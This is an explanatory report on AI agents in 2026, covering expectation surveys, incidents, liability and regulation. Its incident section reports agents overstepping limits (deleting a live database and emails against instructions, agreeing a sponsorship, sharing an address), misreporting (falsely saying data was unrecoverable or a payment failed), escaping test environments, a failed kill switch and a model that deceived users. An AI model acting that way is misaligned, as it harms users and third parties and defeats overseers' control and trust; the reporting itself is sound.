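People who build AI expect far more from it than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff responded.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
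|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

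Anthropic calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each person's survey answers into its own economic model; the respondents did not forecast them. An economy growing at 17.1% a year would double in about four and a half years, compared with 13 years at 5.4%. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the two rates. Even the public's answers imply about twice the usual growth of the US economy, which is some reason to doubt the model.

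Staff may know something the public doesn't, because they use the newest models every day. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI saved them. The survey methods also differed. The public survey used an online panel of volunteers and, unlike the staff survey, offered a "don't know" option. Between 12% and 21% of respondents chose that option, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers.

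These expectations affect the race even if they are wrong. Company leaders who share them will expect to gain much more from releasing early, and so from dropping a safeguard, than their customers' present savings would justify.

Outside forecasters are more cautious, though about a harder milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made by a panel between 20 April and 11 May. The panel included superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The milestone is an AI on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

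The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% closer to the late 2050s than to 2050.

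The Anthropic staff's forecast about 2030 and the panel's forecast about 2050 could both be right. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery, or do most of the work at an AI company, while still lagging behind the best people in a few other occupations. Agents could also earn a great deal of money long before they met the panel's standard.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts are more relevant to the market for agents in the next few years. Experts expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. When the survey opened, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. In 18 days, AI had made more than four-fifths of the progress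 that experts expected by December. This suggests that the panel underestimates how fast these abilities improve, though one software benchmark can't show that the 2050 date is too late.

Managers, by contrast, have overestimated how likely AI is to shrink their own firms' workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected a reduction within a year. In 2026, only about half that share reported one. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year, and if they are overestimating by the same proportion, about 20% will see one.

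## Reported incidents and who bears the cost

Controlled tests cover only the situations that researchers think to set up. Incident reports describe what agents have done to ordinary users, and sometimes who bore the loss.

### Deleted data

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and had told it to change nothing more without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back, so he mainly lost time. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

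In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive and told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was working on. Yue later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, which dropped her instruction. She said it afterwards saved the rule to its long-term memory.

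Both users had told the agent to ask before acting, but that instruction was only text, and it worked only if the model retained and followed it. Replit's change is more dependable because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to, even if it loses its instructions. Yue couldn't ask a provider for a refund or a redesign because OpenClaw's users run it themselves.

### Unwanted spending

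The best-documented case of unwanted spending by one of the new personal agents is in Brown's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a reporter's account of booking a hotel in Santa Monica. The details here come from Le Fil IA's AI-written French summary, *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). Brown asked for two nights at a Marriott. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When Brown sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one of them, which saved Brown $408 plus taxes and fees.

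Asking for approval before each payment is weak protection against this kind of mistake, because a user who reads that a payment has failed will probably approve another attempt.

An agent can also commit its user to a payment without having access to a card. The Star (2026) reports that a man named Heyneman left an agent working overnight and woke up to find it had agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay the bill. A $500 card limit would have blocked a charge that large, but the agent could still have agreed to the sponsorship.

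No case of unwanted spending by Dots or Grok Bot is as well documented. That is weak evidence of safety, especially for Dots, which have been on sale for only about two months. OpenAI also requires approval for a Dot's purchases, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who said that agents inside customers' accounts had acted independently of their users' instructions. Some of the banks want to keep agents out, which gives them a reason to publicize such problems. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said the bank won't let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them. Ma adds that the network upgrades companies are making to block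 agents may have contributed to a recent surge in outages, including at Chase, Wells Fargo and United Airlines. If so, efforts to block agents have already disrupted services for people who have never used one.

### Private information in the wrong hands

In September 2026, Meta's AI agent Muse invited a stranger to the home of Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer who had let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the incident. A buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard. Muse agreed a price, gave him Robb's address in Toronto and, when he arrived with his wife and daughter, told him that Robb was there. Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and Robb wrote to him a day later to explain.

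Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Meta began an investigation, and it was not yet clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb and Meta could reasonably disagree, since buyers need a pickup address to collect what they bought. But Usman had accepted no terms and thought he was writing to Robb.

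Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot posted a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack after several agents shared one cloud computer. SpaceXAI markets the ability to run a team of Bots as an advantage, but agents that share a computer can also share the data on it.

Some apparent data leaks may be information the agent made up. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on posts by Meta employees. One of them used Muse for fishing forecasts and had never discussed banking with it. One forecast also gave his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, and he feared they were somebody else's. A member of Meta's AI team replied that Muse seemed to be making things up because of built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions, and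 that the made-up details tended to be about money and security.

If that is right, nobody's balance leaked, but a user has no way to tell an invented balance from a leaked one. The explanation also connects the fault to Meta's business, because the prompts that caused it were meant to keep people using the product. Another employee's complaint was about real data. Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she hadn't connected. A colleague found that his Muse could read Android notifications by default, whereas Meta says users have to opt in. Meta also says staff test different versions from the public's, and it described the episodes as isolated, according to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026).

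In an earlier incident at Meta, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could then see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled.

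### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious incidents happened during the providers' own tests. AI companies normally use a closed environment to test whether their models can break into computers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped these environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report in December. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta became the third large developer to report unexpected behaviour by agents in security tests. Meta disclosed this a day after it launched its first coding agent, Muse Code.

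It is unclear what these break-ins cost the owners of the other systems. Unlike the incidents with personal agents, they involved no customer who had delegated too much or written a vague instruction. The provider chose the task, built the environment and supervised the agent, so it had more control than any Muse user has. TechSpot reported in September that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

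These companies deserve credit for disclosing the problems. But a company that reports its failures will look worse than one that hides them, at least until regulators require everyone to report.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The same number of news stories can be compatible with very different failure rates, depending on what share of failures the press reports. Suppose 10 million people each give Muse 20 tasks a month, and the press reports ten failures that month. If it reports one failure in 1,000, then 10,000 of the 200 million tasks went wrong, or one in 20,000. If it reports one failure in 100,000, then a million tasks went wrong, or one in 200.

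The people in these stories also aren't typical users. Brown is a reporter, Robb reviews technology and Yue works in AI, so they noticed the fault, knew what it was and had an audience. Someone who pays $40 too much for a hotel may never find out. Muse appears in more of these stories than Dots do, but it also has far more users, so the stories can't show which agent is safer. Experiments can measure how often agents fail because researchers count every attempt, including those where nothing goes wrong, though the tasks are artificial.

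Incident reports are better for finding out how things go wrong. A single case is enough to show that an agent can forget an instruction to ask before acting.

### Why Muse launched on time

In the weeks before Muse's launch on 8 September, Meta's engineers found several security flaws in it. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive databases inside Meta, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which relied on internal documents and an unnamed source at the company. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg. Meta began an emergency effort to fix it on 27 August, and several teams worked nights and weekends. According to an internal post, the effort lasted a "handful of weeks", so some of the work probably continued after the public started using Muse.

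Koebler's source felt Meta wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and called the results "half-baked protections". The source added that many senior engineers think a massive data breach is inevitable. PYMNTS reports that Muse launched despite internal concerns about how it handles sensitive data. Later in September, Meta strengthened its safety warning to users after an outside researcher reported another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine (Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026)).

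This is fairly good evidence that Meta treated the launch date as fixed and fitted the security work around it. Delay would have been expensive. Meta's shares rose more than 11% in a single trading session after the launch.

But it doesn't prove that competition made Muse unsafe. Koebler notes that a late security push isn't necessarily unusual for a major product. The engineers found these flaws before launch, and Meta now offers outsiders up to $300,000 for finding another as serious. An anonymous engineer may see the worst of one team's work without knowing what other teams did. Companies without rivals also rush to meet launch dates.

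### Why OpenAI shelved a model and launched Dots

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The model deceived users. It had also become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra.

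Companies that sell agents want persistent models, since an agent that stops at the first error message is of little use. But persistence can also lead an agent to look for a way around a refusal. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can give up a more capable model during a race, and that internal tests can change what it releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, however, because it had another model ready and could launch Dots on the planned day without GPT-6.1 Astra. In the earlier formula, a provider drops a safeguard if its gain, G, exceeds the expected cost of getting caught. For OpenAI, G was only the difference between the two models. Meta had no older Muse to release, so a delay would have held up the whole launch. A fault that affected every model OpenAI could use would be a harder test of its standards.

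Competition may have influenced the launch of Dots more than it influenced the choice of model. In March, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had told staff that the company couldn't let side quests distract it. *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Dots arrived three weeks after Muse and that voice commands failed during the live demonstration, which suggests some hurry. But OpenAI launched Dots at its annual developer conference, which it had scheduled in advance, so the one-day gap between the two announcements is weak evidence that OpenAI rushed. Shelving one model also doesn't prove that the older one was safe enough to be given access to people's accounts.

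### Who pays for a mistaken $900 ticket

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Lisbon, and it buys a nonrefundable $900 ticket. The airline has done nothing wrong, because it sold what the agent ordered.

The user's best first step is to contact the airline quickly. For bookings made directly with an airline at least a week before the flight, US rules generally require the airline either to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. A user who gets a clear confirmation and reads it that evening may lose nothing, but one who discovers an unwanted booking a week later depends on the airline's goodwill.

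**The credit card company.** By law, an American cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a card. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and this user gave the agent the card to buy a ticket. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, calls this "the new refund trap" in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. The user can also dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline delivered the ticket. According to Kiplinger, American Express is currently the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

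The bank may bear some of the loss if the user paid by debit card or transfer. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card within two business days. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the other person access to the account, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary adds that the customer is liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, such as a relative who borrows a card for groceries and buys a television. Regulators had people in mind, and nobody has settled whether software counts as a person. This may make little difference here, because if the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer.

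**The provider.** OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the same limit applies to Dots, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $900, even after proving that OpenAI was at fault. A free user could recover only $100. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, but few people would hire a lawyer over $900. Users of SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, which can now phone businesses to negotiate bills and book appointments, are legally responsible for its calls (PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026)).

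Insurance for AI mistakes mostly protects businesses. An individual whose AI agent buys the wrong plane ticket will rarely have a policy that covers it. Armilla sells companies a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when their AI performs badly. Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

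The user therefore probably pays, but a small change in the facts can change the answer:

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the $900 |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the request | The user |
| The user approved the wrong ticket without reading it | The user |
| The airline took the money and never issued a ticket | The airline, after a card dispute |
| A thief stole the card number and bought a ticket | The card company or the seller, except for up to $50 |
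| The user told the bank to stop the agent's transfers, and it made another | The bank |
| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into paying a thief | Unsettled |

In the last case, the user can argue that they gave access to the agent but never to the thief. That is a better argument than the user has in the first case, but the bank could answer that the agent made the payment with the access its user gave it. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

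The bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A signed mandate for "a refundable ticket" would record what the customer authorised. That would help the customer make a claim against the provider, although a purchase that broke the mandate still wouldn't count as unauthorised under Regulation E.

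For now, users can limit their own losses. Painter recommends giving agents read-only access where possible, and otherwise a separate bank account with a small balance and instant alerts. A $300 balance would have stopped the agent from buying the $900 ticket, but it would also have blocked a correct purchase at that price.

### What the Air Canada ruling means for agents

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but Air Canada later refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after purchase. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered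 Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

That case favored consumers, but its logic could work against them when they use their own agents. Air Canada had to pay because the chatbot spoke for the airline. Muse spoke for Robb when it agreed to sell his keyboard, and Heyneman's agent spoke for Heyneman when it agreed to the sponsorship. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets electronic agents form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. A seller could therefore argue that the user must keep the agent's promise. The user could reply that the seller knew, or should have known, that the agent had no authority to make it.

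The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, including American ones. The tribunal also didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot, which is the question that matters most to providers.

### What governments have done so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and has requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it could use against a provider that promises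 users more control over an agent than they have. It hasn't accused either company of breaking the law, but an inquiry can still be expensive, and Anthropic has warned that this one may force it to change how it designs its models.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026 over agents that left their test environments, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the rules don't apply to an agent that escapes before release, even if it is more dangerous than the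 agents on sale.

Liability law could compensate people harmed by agents, which neither an FTC case nor a European fine would do automatically. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Companies whose systems an agent hacked would most clearly benefit. Usman might qualify too, though a wasted evening is hard to value in money. The user with the $900 ticket probably wouldn't, because that user is the provider's customer, not a third party. The draft is a long way from becoming law, and most of its measures would take another 18 months to start.

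From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, under which software counts as a product and its maker can be liable for defects. The directive covers destroyed personal data, such as a private inbox, but not purely financial losses, such as the plane ticket. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, so it may not help someone whose emails OpenClaw deletes.

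### Should providers be liable?

The main argument for making providers liable is that they can do the most to prevent mistakes. If an agent buys 5,000 people the wrong ticket from the same airline's website, each user sees only one error, but the provider can see them all and fix the cause. Users are also poor at catching errors. Because current terms leave users with most of the loss, providers have too little reason to add checks that use more computing power.

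Liability would change this calculation. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 tickets at $900 each, and the provider earns a 2% commission, or $18,000. If 2% of the purchases go wrong and the provider has to refund them in full, the refunds also cost $18,000 and the provider earns nothing. If it cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, it pays $900 in refunds and keeps $17,100. A provider that can't reach that standard would have to charge more or stop selling tickets.

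Refunds would also spread the cost. A family may struggle to absorb a $900 mistake, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, the provider could cover all such mistakes by adding 90 cents to each ticket.

Opponents reply that users, not the provider, write the instructions, choose which accounts to connect and decide whether to read the confirmation. If the provider always pays, users have less reason to be careful. Some will also make false claims. A customer who changes their mind about Lisbon could say the agent misunderstood, and if 20 customers in 1,000 did so, false claims would cost the provider 20 times as much as the one real mistake.

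Providers could respond to liability by asking for approval at every step, which would protect them legally but make their agents much less useful. Large companies could also bear the risk more easily than startups, so a strict rule might leave users with fewer agents to choose from. It is also often hard to say who the provider is. Instinct, for example, built its agent largely from other companies' models. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the fault could lie with the model, Instinct's software or a confusing airline website.

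These objections are much stronger for a customer's own losses than for harm to third parties. Usman couldn't have written better instructions for Robb's agent, and a company hacked by an escaped agent can't read the confirmation before the agent acts. The case for making the provider liable to third parties is strong, particularly when the agent was in the provider's own test. The provider could still recover part of the cost from a user who had told the agent to do something harmful.

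For customers, a more sensible rule would divide the loss according to what the record shows they asked for and approved. If the user asked for a refundable ticket and the agent bought another kind, the provider should pay. If the user asked only for "a flight to Lisbon", or approved a page that clearly showed the fare conditions, the user should pay. This would discourage careless instructions and most false claims, and give providers a reason to keep honest logs. But the provider usually holds those logs, so the rule would work only if users could get a copy that the provider can't alter.
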